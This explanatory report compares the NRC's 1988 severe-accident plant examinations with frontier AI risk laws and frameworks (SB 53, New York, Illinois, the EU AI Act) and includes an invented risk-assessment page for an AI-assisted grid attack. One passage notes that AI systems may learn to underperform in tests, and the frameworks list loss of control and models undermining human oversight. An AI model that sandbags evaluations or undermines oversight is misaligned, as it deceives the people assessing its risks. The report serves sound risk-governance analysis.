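# Adapting mandatory nuclear plant risk self-examinations to frontier AI developers

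## Background: reactor risk studies and AI developers' safety reports

On 23 November 1988 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, sent a letter asking every company that operated or was building a nuclear power plant to study how its plant could suffer a severe accident and report what it found. The letter, *Individual Plant Examination for Severe Accident Vulnerabilities* (1988), is known as Generic Letter 88-20, and each study is called an Individual Plant Examination (IPE). The companies sent in their reports, or submittals, over the following years, and NRC staff then published a report comparing them.

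Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now have superficially similar legal duties. Since January 2026, California has required the largest of them to publish how they assess catastrophic risks from their models, along with a summary of the results. But each company uses its own method, and the state does not require any agency to compare the assessments. Some AI risk researchers want the field to borrow more from nuclear practice. How much of the 1988 arrangement could carry over depends partly on what a reactor study is and where its numbers come from.

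### How a reactor risk study works

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down. The chain reaction stops within seconds, but the by-products of fission keep releasing heat as they decay, at about 6 percent of the reactor's full power at first and well under 1 percent after a day. Pumps have to carry that heat away. If they stop for long enough, the fuel overheats and melts, and radioactive material escapes into the containment, the thick sealed building around the reactor. An accident that goes this far is called a severe accident.

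The older way to show that a plant is safe is called deterministic safety analysis. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes this method. The designer takes a short list of credible accidents, such as the break of a large coolant pipe, assumes that the worst single failure of a safety system happens at the same time, and shows that the plant still stays within fixed limits, for instance on fuel temperature. The plant either passes or fails, and the analysis does not consider how likely the pipe is to break. Most severe accidents are not on such a list because they require several failures in a row.

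Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) covers those combinations. The analyst tries to list every way an accident could unfold, which for a real plant means thousands of sequences, and uses operating records, component tests and expert judgment to estimate how often each would happen. The analyst aims for realistic estimates, whereas deterministic analysis is deliberately pessimistic.

Analysts use an event tree to lay out possible sequences of events. The tree starts from an initiating event, which upsets normal operation, and branches at each safeguard that should respond, depending on whether it works or fails. Each path leads to an end state, the outcome at which the analyst stops following the sequence and counts it.

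The following example is illustrative: the numbers are round ones and describe no real plant. Suppose storms and grid faults cut a plant off from outside electricity 0.03 times a year, or about once in 33 years. Two emergency diesel generators should then start, and the probability that both fail is 0.002. Batteries and a steam-driven pump can still cool the core for some hours. The probability that nobody restores power before they give out is 0.1. The frequency of the whole sequence is then

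0.03 per year × 0.002 × 0.1 = 0.000006 per year,

which is 6 in a million a year, or once in roughly 167,000 years of operation. The event tree has two other paths, and both end well.

| After the loss of outside power | Calculation | Frequency per year | End state |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one generator runs | 0.03 × 0.998 | 0.02994 | Core intact |
| Both generators fail, power returns in time | 0.03 × 0.002 × 0.9 | 0.000054 | Core intact |
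| Both generators fail, power returns too late | 0.03 × 0.002 × 0.1 | 0.000006 | Core damage |

The three frequencies add up to 0.03, as they must. Only the initiating event has its own frequency, measured in occurrences per year. The 0.002 and the 0.1 are conditional probabilities, which assume that everything earlier in the sequence has already gone wrong. An analyst can easily make the mistake of using the chance of a slow recovery on an ordinary day as the last probability. A storm bad enough to bring down the grid may also block the roads that repair crews need, making a slow recovery more likely.

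The analyst calculates the 0.002 with a fault tree, which traces a failure back to its possible causes, and those to their own causes, until it reaches parts with recorded failure rates. If any one of several causes would be enough, the analyst adds their probabilities, which is a good approximation when they are small. If all of them have to occur together, the analyst multiplies their probabilities, provided the causes are independent. Suppose each generator fails to start with probability 0.008 and starts but soon stops with probability 0.012. Each generator then fails with probability 0.02, and both fail with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 if their failures are independent.

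But the two generators may use fuel from the same bad delivery, or one mechanic may have made the same mistake on both. A common-cause failure is a single cause that disables several supposedly separate safeguards at once. If its probability here is 0.0016, the total probability that both generators fail is 0.002. An analyst who left it out would have estimated the frequency of the whole accident sequence at 1.2 in a million a year, a fifth of the correct figure, and checking the arithmetic would not have revealed the mistake.

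The core damage frequency is the estimated number of accidents per reactor-year that badly damage the core. It is calculated by adding up the frequencies of all sequences that end in core damage. If the other sequences at the imaginary plant came to 44 in a million, its core damage frequency would be 50 in a million, or one accident in 20,000 years. A hundred such reactors together would have one about every 200 years. The breakdown is often more useful to the operator than the total. Loss of power accounts for 12 percent of the risk at this plant, and a third generator would remove only part of that.

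Core damage need not hurt anybody outside the plant, so a PRA can stop at any of three levels, which the NRC defined in a footnote to the 1988 letter:

- Level 1 gives the frequency of core damage, from an analysis of the plant's systems and of what its staff do.
- Level 2 follows the damaged core through the physics and chemistry of the accident, to find out whether the containment holds and how much radioactive material gets out.
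- Level 3 covers what happens beyond the fence: how the material travels, where it settles, and what it does to people's health.

If the containment failed in one in ten of the accidents in the example, a Level 2 study would estimate the frequency of a release by this route at 0.6 in a million per year. A Level 3 study would also need wind records and a population map. Uncertainty tends to grow with each level. In the letter, the NRC conceded that experts held "a wide range of views" about how likely some events inside a containment were.

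### From the 1975 study to the comparison reports

Probabilistic risk assessment was more than a decade old when the NRC asked all plant operators to apply it. According to Touzet and colleagues, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first to combine event trees and fault trees systematically to quantify the risk of complex accidents. Four years later, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted after a series of equipment faults and operator errors. Touzet and colleagues argue that the accident validated the probabilistic approach, because deterministic analysis had struggled to foresee that kind of cascade. But the accident supported only the practice of tracing how small failures and human mistakes combine, since a single accident cannot confirm an estimated frequency.

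In August 1985 the NRC's commissioners issued a policy statement on severe accidents, which concluded that existing plants posed no undue risk to the public and that there was no present basis for new general rules. But the commissioners had also learned from PRAs of individual plants that a systematic study tends to find weak points peculiar to one plant, some of which are cheap to fix. The NRC based its 1988 request on this finding. It wanted each operator to understand how a severe accident would unfold at its plant and which sequences were most likely, to assess the overall probabilities more quantitatively, and to reduce them where necessary by changing equipment or procedures.

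The problem of removing heat after shutdown shows why the NRC wanted each plant examined individually. Its staff had considered a general remedy, such as a dedicated cooling system for every reactor, and concluded that it would not be worth the cost. Whether a plant could reliably cool its core depended on its particular details, so each plant had to be examined. An IPE was therefore more like a search for weaknesses than a test with a pass mark, although the NRC could still order changes if the search revealed a breach of its regulations.

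The 1988 letter covered only accidents that begin inside the plant's own systems, including floods from burst pipes. In June 1991 the NRC extended the request with *Individual Plant Examination of External Events (IPEEE) for Severe Accident Vulnerabilities* (1991), which added earthquakes, fires within the plant, high winds and tornadoes, floods from outside, and accidents on nearby transport routes or at nearby facilities. The staff had delayed including these for more than two years while they worked out which hazards mattered and which methods were adequate.

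In 1988 the NRC had asked for a "more quantitative" understanding of the probabilities, but for external events such as earthquakes it later asked for a "qualitative" understanding of the overall likelihood. It also accepted some methods that produce no accident frequency. An operator could estimate how strong an earthquake the plant would withstand without estimating how often one that strong would occur. The NRC called the knowledge gained and the resulting improvements the key outcome. This precedent matters for AI because its risks are even harder to quantify.

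In the same supplement, the agency committed to collect and share the important findings. It published two "perspectives" reports comparing the studies, one on internal events in 1997 and one on external events in 2002.

### What AI developers must assess and publish in late 2026

Reactors are easy to recognise, but lawmakers who wanted to single out the most capable AI models have mostly had to rely on the amount of computation used to train them.

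California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting later rounds of training. It places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the preceding year. According to the copy of the act in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53*, 2025), a large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework includes how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it tests whether a model has reached them, and what it does if one has. With each new model, the developer must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and their results. It must send the state's Office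 of Emergency Services separate summaries about models that it uses internally. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

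New York has largely copied California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments bring the act into line with California's. The amended text from the New York State Senate has the same computation and revenue thresholds and the same definition of catastrophic risk, and limits the act to models developed, deployed or operated in the state. The core duty is also the same apart from some wording. In California, a developer's framework must describe how it "approaches" each topic, while in New York it must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. The New York act takes effect on 1 January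 2027.

Illinois followed with its own law on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify its one large addition as a yearly independent audit of the developer's compliance with the act. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the duties on frameworks and audits do not apply until 1 January 2028. The firm regards the three states' laws together as a national standard in practice, since the developers will offer their models in all three states.

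The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, though a provider can try to show that its model is an exception, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. The Act's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) requires providers to evaluate these models by standardised methods, including attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks at the level of the Union. An annotated edition of *Article 55* dates these duties from 2 August 2025. The article does not require providers to publish the assessment.

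Providers can show that they comply by following a code of practice. Until a European standard exists, those who do not must satisfy the European Commission by other adequate means (the paragraph is reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*). The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI appeared in 2025, and Touzet and colleagues note that it explicitly calls on signatories to model systemic risks. None of the three state laws comes as close to calling for a reactor-style study.

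The gap is clearest in California's SB 53, which defines catastrophe by deaths and dollar losses, the kind of outcome a Level 3 PRA estimates. But the developer has to define and test capabilities, such as whether the model could help someone make a weapon. Touzet and colleagues argue that a capability is a source of risk rather than a risk itself, and that a capability score is only ever an input to a risk model. Such a score is a little like a figure for how much radioactive material a reactor core contains. That figure matters a great deal for how bad an accident could be, but it includes no initiating event, safeguards or frequency. A developer may trace the steps from capability to harm and put numbers on them, but SB 53 does not require it to.

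*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This is an argument against writing a method into statute, but it applies less to the approach of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stated what it wanted to learn and let operators choose among several methods.

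### Proposals to borrow from nuclear practice

The most direct attempt to apply PRA to AI is *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment. They object that assessors currently test for the dangers they happen to have thought of and seldom write down their assumptions. They also point out that a test can only set a lower limit on what a model can do, because failing to elicit a capability does not prove that the model lacks it.

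In their framework, the assessor works through a catalogue of the system's "aspects": its capabilities, specialist knowledge, tools and access. For each aspect, the assessor looks for hazards, traces the steps by which each hazard could harm society, and rates the result for severity and likelihood. The tracing runs both forwards from the system and backwards from the harm, much as it does in event trees and fault trees. The assessor records the evidence and assumptions with each rating. A workbook then combines the ratings into a report card, which developers, evaluators or regulators can compare with their own criteria for acceptable risk.

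Touzet and colleagues quote the formula that the framework uses for likelihood:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given the misuse).

This has the same form as the sequence of the grid, the generators and the late repair, with each factor conditional on the ones before it, but the inputs differ. Where records of past failures are scarce or missing, Wisakanto and colleagues ask the assessor for a band, perhaps an order of magnitude wide, instead of a point value such as 0.002. They use nine likelihood levels and six severity levels, which range from marginal to globally catastrophic.

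Bands reflect an analyst's uncertainty, but multiplying them loses a lot of precision. Suppose the reactor analyst knew only that the frequency of power loss was between 0.01 and 0.1 a year, the chance of a double generator failure between 0.001 and 0.01, and the chance of a late repair between 0.1 and 1. The frequency of core damage could then be anything from one in a million to one in a thousand a year. The extremes are unlikely if the errors are unrelated, because all three factors would have to be at the same end of their bands. Even so, such a wide range would not distinguish a good plant from a bad one, though it would still help rank sequences whose estimates are several bands apart. Wisakanto and colleagues criticize the developers' safety frameworks for sorting complicated risks into coarse categories. Their own bands avoid the same criticism only because each rating comes with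 a scenario and a list of assumptions that others can check.

Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that reactor risk methods are hard to transfer to AI. An engineer can divide a power system into generators, lines and breakers, and calculate how often the whole fails from how often the parts do. Nobody can yet do this with a large neural network, whose workings come from training rather than a design. The system also changes with every new round of training, and it may fail in ways that no analyst included in the fault tree. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while it runs. The deepest difference from the reactor case is that a fault tree for such a system would have no basic parts with known failure rates.

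Touzet and colleagues, most of them at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, published their survey in December 2025. They focus more on who should do what than on any single method. They compared how nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations use risk models, then sketched one possible arrangement for AI. The regulator would require developers to model risk through explicit scenarios that account for how the steps depend on one another. Independent experts would audit the models. Before a system's release, the regulator would compare the estimated risk with a limit society had set in advance. They leave policymakers to set that limit and to decide who models, who audits and how widely the results are shared. Their proposed audit goes further than the one in Illinois, where an auditor can confirm that a company followed its framework without checking whether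 its assessment of the risk is right.

The survey also cautions against relying on PRA alone, since all five industries combine probabilistic estimates with deterministic requirements. A reactor had to meet the deterministic requirements before the regulator asked its owner for an IPE, so the 1988 studies added to an existing licensing system. AI developers have no comparable base, because they cannot show from first principles that a model will stay within fixed limits. Touzet and colleagues therefore want research into AI components that engineers could prove safe. They also admit that nobody can list every way in which a general-purpose system might cause harm, so modellers would have to concentrate on the scenarios that contribute most to the risk. They add that risk models may lose accuracy as AI systems improve, particularly if the systems learn to underperform in tests.

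Their proposal also differs from the NRC's programme in what it compares. Touzet and colleagues would have a regulator compare each developer's estimate with a limit, which requires agreement on the limit and estimates accurate enough to show which side of it a system falls on. The NRC compared the plants' studies with one another in its comparison reports. A regulator can do that without a limit and with fairly rough numbers, as long as the studies cover the same topics.

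## One order and one scope for every operator

The NRC wanted reactor studies it could compare, so it sent every operator the same letter and, nine months later, the same table of contents. It left some important terms undefined, and operators interpreted them differently. AI developers have less in common to begin with, because their safety frameworks differ even on which catastrophes to study.

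### The request and its terms

Generic Letter 88-20 was formally a request for information. The NRC made it under 10 CFR 50.54(f), a standard condition of reactor licences. The condition requires a licensee, on request, to submit statements signed under oath or affirmation that help the NRC decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke the licence. The NRC uses the oath or affirmation mainly to make signers more aware of their legal duty to tell the truth. The condition entitled the NRC to answers, but the NRC needed other powers to order repairs.

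The deadlines depended on guidance that did not yet exist. The NRC issued a draft in January 1989, held a three-day workshop in Fort Worth, Texas, took written comments from 11 parties, and published the final version that August as *Individual Plant Examination* (NRC, 1989). Operators then had 60 days to propose a method and a schedule. The NRC expected results within three years, or sooner from operators that already had a suitable PRA.

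The NRC estimated that each response would take 8,100 person-hours, or about four people working for a year. Operators eventually sent in 75 responses covering 108 reactor units, according to *Core damage frequency perspectives based on IPE results*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories. If the estimate was right, the industry spent about 600,000 person-hours.

An operator could choose among three methods:

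- a PRA to at least Level 1, with an added analysis of how the containment would perform;
- a simpler method from IDCOR, the industry's own research programme on severe accidents, with improvements that NRC staff had specified;
- any other systematic method that the staff accepted.

This freedom mattered little for core damage frequency because every operator took a PRA approach, as the NRC recorded in the draft of its comparison report, *Individual Plant Examination Program* (NRC, 1996). The agency had encouraged this by pointing out that a PRA could also support licence change requests and help an owner show that a problem found elsewhere did not apply to its plant.

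The NRC asked operators to use their own staff as much as possible, so that the people who ran the plant would learn from the analysis and build it into procedures and training. The drawback was that the analysts worked for a company with a stake in the results. As a partial remedy, the NRC asked for a formal review by other company employees who had not produced the study. Operators had to state in their submittals who the reviewers were, what they had criticised and how the analysts had responded.

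The NRC also limited wishful thinking about how operators would behave in an accident. If an analyst assumed that they would take some action, the company was to have a written procedure giving assurance that they could and would take it.

### Results to the regulator, analysis kept by the operator

The NRC split the documents into two tiers. The first tier was the submittal, which had seven standard chapters. It contained the event trees, the data and where they came from, the main assumptions and sources of uncertainty, and the planned improvements. It also contained fault trees, but only for the systems that contributed most to the risk.

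The second tier was the examination itself, including the remaining fault trees and the notes from inspections on foot. The operator kept these for the life of the licence unless newer versions replaced them. The NRC required the archive to be detailed enough for an independent expert to reproduce any part of the calculations without ambiguity. This arrangement spared the agency a large amount of paper but limited outsiders to the summaries.

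The main thresholds for reporting an accident sequence were a core damage frequency of one in a million per reactor-year, or 5 percent of the plant's total. The loss-of-power sequence at the imaginary plant in the previous section would have exceeded both, since it had a frequency of six in a million and made up 12 percent of the total. Operators also had to report any sequence their engineers judged important, even if it fell below the thresholds. The NRC said the thresholds determined only what to report, not what counted as a vulnerability.

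### What the NRC could do with the findings

The NRC foresaw three outcomes. If a submittal showed that a plant broke existing regulations, the operator would have to correct the violation, and cost would matter only in choosing how. If the plant met the regulations but a change would add substantial protection at a justifiable cost, the staff would recommend the change and support it with an analysis. Otherwise, the agency would suggest no changes unless significant new safety information emerged.

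The second outcome depended on the backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109, which limits the NRC's power to impose new requirements on existing plants. Under the current text (*Backfitting* in the eCFR, the federal government's online regulations), a proposed change must substantially increase overall protection, and that increase must justify the direct and indirect costs, including those of shutting the plant down to do the work. Neither requirement applies when the NRC finds that a change is necessary for compliance or for adequate protection of the public.

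A rough calculation shows how the cost test works. Suppose the imaginary plant has 20 years left to run. Its loss-of-power sequence leads to a radioactive release 0.6 times in a million years, and a release would expose the surrounding population to 5 million person-rem, which is the radiation dose added up over everybody exposed. Removing the sequence entirely would then avert

0.0000006 × 20 × 5,000,000 = 60 person-rem.

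In 1988 the commissioners were asking whether $1,000 per person-rem was still an appropriate yardstick. At that rate the change is worth $60,000, which might pay for a new procedure but not for a third diesel generator. They had also asked how to treat the owner's averted losses. If core damage would cost the owner $5 billion, removing the sequence saves a further 0.000006 × 20 × $5 billion = $600,000, ten times the benefit to the public. Whether the change is worth making therefore depends heavily on which losses the regulator counts, even when nobody disputes the frequencies.

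### Undefined terms and late standards

The letter's stated purpose was to find vulnerabilities, but neither the letter nor the later guidance defined the term. The NRC asked each operator to explain its own criteria, and the draft comparison report sorted those criteria into rough groups.

| Share of plants | Basis for calling something a vulnerability |
|---|---|
| About 20% | Guidelines from the industry body NUMARC; many operators used only the top level, a group of sequences above 1 in 10,000 per year or above half of the plant's core damage frequency |
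| About 25% | NRC safety-goal figures, such as a total core damage frequency above 1 in 10,000 per year |
| About 25% | A "significant" or "disproportionate" share of the total, usually with no number |
| About 30% | No criterion that the NRC could identify |

A plant could have a total core damage frequency of 2 in 10,000 a year, with one group of sequences contributing 40 percent. Under the top NUMARC level, the plant would have no vulnerability because the group stays below both limits. Under the safety-goal figure, the total would be twice the limit, and the operator would have to look for the cause. Three submittals, for Browns Ferry, Sequoyah and Watts Bar, used a limit of 5 in 10,000, which the plant would easily meet. At Turkey Point, the operator considered only issues where it had the highest confidence in its results, so an uncertain danger might not have counted.

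Only about 20 percent of plants declared any vulnerability, a figure that also appears in *Perspectives on plant vulnerabilities & other plant and containment improvements* (1996), another Sandia paper. The figure is a poor measure of how safe the plants were, because an operator could avoid declaring a vulnerability by choosing a lenient criterion. Nearly all the plants still identified possible improvements, and the NRC thought that some of the resulting changes might never have happened without the studies. The lack of a definition made it harder to compare plants, but it did less harm to the search for weaknesses.

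Definitions of core damage varied too. For boiling-water reactors, one of the two main American types, some analysts counted the core as safe while the fuel stayed below 4,040°F (about 2,230°C). Others required water to cover more than two-thirds of the core, or to stand at least two feet above the bottom of the fuel. Many submittals gave no definition. The choice made no difference for most safety systems, but it mattered for those that deliver only a little water, because part of the fuel may be exposed for a while before the level recovers. Some analysts would count that as core damage and others would not.

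The NRC thought differences in "success criteria" (the minimum equipment that must work to prevent core damage) could be more important. Some analysts took pessimistic criteria from the plant's licensing documents, while others calculated realistic ones. Some of the variation reflected real differences between plants, but it was not always clear from the submittals how much.

The letter listed three published PRA procedure guides that operators could follow, but no standard set minimum requirements for quality. In *Union of Concerned Scientists Report, "Nuclear Plant Risk Studies"* (2000), the NRC's expert advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, agreed with a critic that such standards were necessary and noted that several bodies were still writing them. The committee hoped that a standard would make results depend less on which team did the analysis. That dependence was one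 reason why even twin plants could report different figures.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) issued its first PRA standard on 5 April 2002, more than 13 years after the letter, according to the NRC's *An Approach for Determining the Technical Adequacy of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results* (2002). The standard covered accidents at full power that begin inside the plant, except fires. Reactor owners had meanwhile set up a peer review programme. The NRC's *Risk-Informed Activities Technical Guidance Program* explains that a standard and a peer review together let NRC staff concentrate on a study's key assumptions and the reviewers' concerns instead of examining the whole study in depth.

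If the NRC had waited for the standard, it would have delayed the studies by more than a decade. An AI regulator could likewise start before the methods mature, but it could avoid some of the confusion by defining a few terms first. It could not simply adopt the reactor standard, because much of what AI laws address is deliberate misuse. The standard's 2022 edition, as summarised by ASME (2022), covers internal and external hazards and explicitly excludes only deliberate human threats, such as sabotage and terrorism.

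### Who could send such a letter to AI developers

The NRC had leverage over plant operators because it licensed them. California does not license AI developers, so it has no licence to suspend. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, instead forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This prohibition partly substitutes for an oath. But the law does not let an agency put a new technical question to every developer at once, as the NRC did.

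The European Commission comes closer. Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets it request documents and further information from the provider of a general-purpose model to assess compliance. Article 93 lets it ask the provider to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since providers of the most capable models must already assess systemic risks, the Commission could plausibly send all of them the same detailed request about how they had done so.

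Some of the letter's terms would need little change. Developers already rely on their own engineers, who know the models best, and could easily report who reviewed the work internally and which criticisms remain unresolved. Having two tiers of documents would also suit AI, because a full analysis of how a model might help with a cyberattack could itself help an attacker. SB 53 already takes a similar approach by letting developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, while requiring them to keep the unredacted text for five years.

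The NRC's reproducibility criterion would be harder to meet. To repeat a test of a model's abilities, an independent analyst would need the same model weights (the numbers that training produces), surrounding software, prompts, and filter settings. A developer that changes any of these without keeping the old version can no longer show how it reached its result.

The three outcomes transfer least well. The NRC could compel a repair when a study exposed a breach of detailed regulations, but few such regulations exist for AI models. To order anything beyond the regulations, it had to compare the cost with the harm averted, which requires at least a rough estimate of how often the harm would occur. Without detailed regulations or such estimates, an AI regulator would mostly have to rely on developers to act on their own findings. The reactor programme gives some reason to think this can work,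 since operators proposed many improvements without being ordered to. But their engineers were usually considering cheap fixes, whereas holding back an AI model for several months is expensive.

### Which catastrophes, and measured how

A common scope would need common end states, which AI developers do not have. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a review by 29 researchers, found that developers mostly decide how much risk to accept using capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra precautions. These thresholds omit external conditions, such as who wants to attack and how well the targets defend themselves. The paper contrasts this with American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

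The thresholds also differ between documents. The table compares SB 53 and the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice with three companies' frameworks: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 2.2, May 2025). Companies revise these frameworks often, and in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the version shown here. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

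| Document | Risk categories | Thresholds and end states |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | CBRN; cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight; loss of control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident; developers set their own capability thresholds |
| EU Code | CBRN; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Developers set their own risk tiers, based at least on capabilities |
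| OpenAI | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | "High" and "Critical" capabilities; severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; models that undermine human control | "Critical capability levels", several of them tied to harm "at severe scale", without a figure |
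| Anthropic | CBRN; automated AI research; cyber operations under study, without a formal threshold | Capability thresholds, such as significant help to people with basic technical training in making a weapon |

A cyberattack that destroyed $20 billion of property and killed nobody would be a catastrophe under Californian law, but it would fall well short of severe harm as OpenAI defined it. Harmful manipulation is a category in the EU Code and at Google DeepMind but not in the other three. The companies also mix different kinds of end state. One of Anthropic's thresholds was a model's ability to do all the work of a junior researcher at the company. That may be an important step towards a disaster, but reaching it does not itself harm anyone, so in a reactor study it would be a point partway along the event tree.

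The reactor operators disagreed about what temperature or water level defined core damage, but they were all counting the same type of event. AI developers would first have to agree on which events to count.

They also use different baselines. Many developers estimate "marginal" risk, the amount that a model adds to existing risk. Ziosi and colleagues found comparisons with human performance, earlier states of the world, the company's previous model and competitors' models. They warn that a moving baseline can hide a steady increase. Suppose each new model raises the yearly probability of some disaster by 20 percent over its predecessor. Every report would describe a modest change, yet after five models the probability would be about 2.5 times what it was at the start (1.2⁵). A fixed baseline, such as the same attackers with no AI model, would reveal the trend.

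The NRC's experience suggests that the regulator should define the end states, the baseline and the reporting thresholds before it sends the letter. It can let developers choose their own methods, since giving plant operators that freedom caused much less trouble than the undefined terms did.

### How often, and of what

A reactor stays much the same for decades, but AI developers replace their models within months. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. A three-year study of GPT-5 would describe a model that hardly anybody still used. This turnover is a bigger obstacle than the amount of work, since 16 people could put in 8,100 hours in about three months.

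Developers could get round this by separating the parts that change slowly from those that change with each model. How well power companies defend their networks, or what equipment a terrorist would need to make a pathogen, does not depend on which model is on sale. A developer could study such questions thoroughly every two or three years and repeat only the tests of the model and its safeguards at each release. There is a precedent in the 1988 letter, which required an operator that reused an old PRA to certify that it reflected the plant's current design and operation.

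The certificate would be harder to give for AI. An engineer who replaces a pump knows which failure rates to revise, but new training can change abilities the developer did not mean to touch. The developer would therefore have to repeat all the tests of capabilities and safeguards, not just those related to the intended improvement. SB 53 already requires transparency reports for substantially modified models as well as new ones, and the EU Code generally calls for an updated report at least every six months on a company's most capable models.

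The regulator would also have to decide what the study should cover. The NRC chose the whole plant, including its staff, procedures and power supply, not just the reactor. The equivalent choice for AI is less obvious. A study of the model alone would leave out account checks and monitoring, which may be the main safeguards against misuse. A study of one deployment, such as a chatbot, would include them but miss what happens when another company adapts the model or connects it to its own tools. Ziosi and colleagues point out that developers have no standard way of listing such dependencies or of assigning responsibility where two companies' systems meet.

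Both options would also miss models used only inside a company. Developers use new models in their own work before release, sometimes with fewer restrictions than customers face, and a thief who copied the weights could remove the safeguards altogether. SB 53 addresses part of the problem by requiring large developers to send the state summaries on internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies.

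The company is probably the best unit to examine, with a separate annex for each major model and type of deployment. It is the closest equivalent to a nuclear plant, because the same organisation controls the staff, the security and the decision to release. Examining the whole company would also keep a developer from avoiding scrutiny by renaming a model. However, the study would be larger, and a serious weakness in one product could get lost among many others. The NRC's rule that operators report any accident sequence above a fixed frequency, however small its share of the total, would help prevent that.

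### A one-page submittal for an attack on a power grid

The following example shows what a common form could look like for a single scenario. The developer, the model (M) and all the figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unit examined | Developer A; public and internal use of M. A separate page covers theft of the weights |
| Scenario | A group with some hacking experience uses M to break into a grid operator's control network and cut off power |
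| End state | At least one million customers without power for 24 hours or longer |
| Baseline | The same groups with public hacking tools but no AI model: about 2 such blackouts in 10,000 years |
| Result | About 3 in 10,000 per year for attacks that M helps; 90% range from 3 in 100,000 to 4 in 1,000 |
| Main uncertainty | If somebody publishes a reliable way round M's safeguards, step 2 could approach certainty for every group at once |
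| Planned improvement | Limit M's advanced hacking functions to verified security firms |
| Internal review | Three staff from outside the project; one objection unresolved, on the skill of the testers |
| Kept by the developer | Weights, test prompts, filter settings, full transcripts |
| Signed by | Chief executive, under oath |

| Step | Safeguards | Estimate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A capable group tries to use M for such an attack | Customer identity checks | 2 to 20 a year | Usage logs, government threat reports |
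| 2. M gives the help it needs | Refusals, account monitoring | 0.05 to 0.5 | Outside testers got usable help in 6 of 40 attempts |
| 3. The group reaches the control network | Separate networks, intrusion alarms | 0.01 to 0.1 (0.001 to 0.01 without M) | Common value from the energy regulator |
| 4. It cuts off a million customers | Protective equipment, control-room staff | 0.05 to 0.5 | Common value |
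| 5. Power stays off for 24 hours | Manual switching, spare parts | 0.02 to 0.2 | Common value |

Multiplying all the lowest estimates gives one blackout in a million years, and multiplying all the highest gives one in ten years. The narrower 90 percent range assumes that the five errors are unrelated and that each true value is equally likely to be anywhere in its band on a logarithmic scale. Even then, the top of the range is more than a hundred times the bottom. About a tenth of the attacks counted in the result would have succeeded without M, so the model adds slightly less than 3 in 10,000 a year to the baseline.

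The end state is a blackout of a stated size and length because people can measure both. SB 53's definition would work less well here, since a long blackout can cost billions in lost business while damaging little property. A further stage of analysis could estimate deaths and costs, as a Level 3 PRA does after the earlier levels.

Developer A has direct knowledge of only the first two steps. It has no special insight into how well a power company separates its networks, and it might choose a convenient number. If the regulator supplies the last three values to every developer, any differences between submittals come from the steps that developers can influence. Suppose Developer B attracts as many hostile groups as A, but its model helps them only a fifth as often. B's result will be a fifth of A's even if the common values are wrong by a factor of 100. The comparison still depends on testers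 having equal skill and time, so a common scope would have to specify both.

Real events can inform the common values. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and the power companies restored it within hours, largely by switching equipment by hand. The attack shows that step 4 is possible on a smaller scale. The quick recovery gives some reason for a low estimate at step 5, at least where crews can still operate the grid manually.

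The two tests of M's safeguards belong together because, as with the diesel generators, a single cause can make both safeguards fail. The software that monitors accounts may also fail to flag a prompt that gets past the model's refusals. The 40 attempts in the example therefore had to defeat both safeguards at once.

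## The regulator's report comparing all the studies

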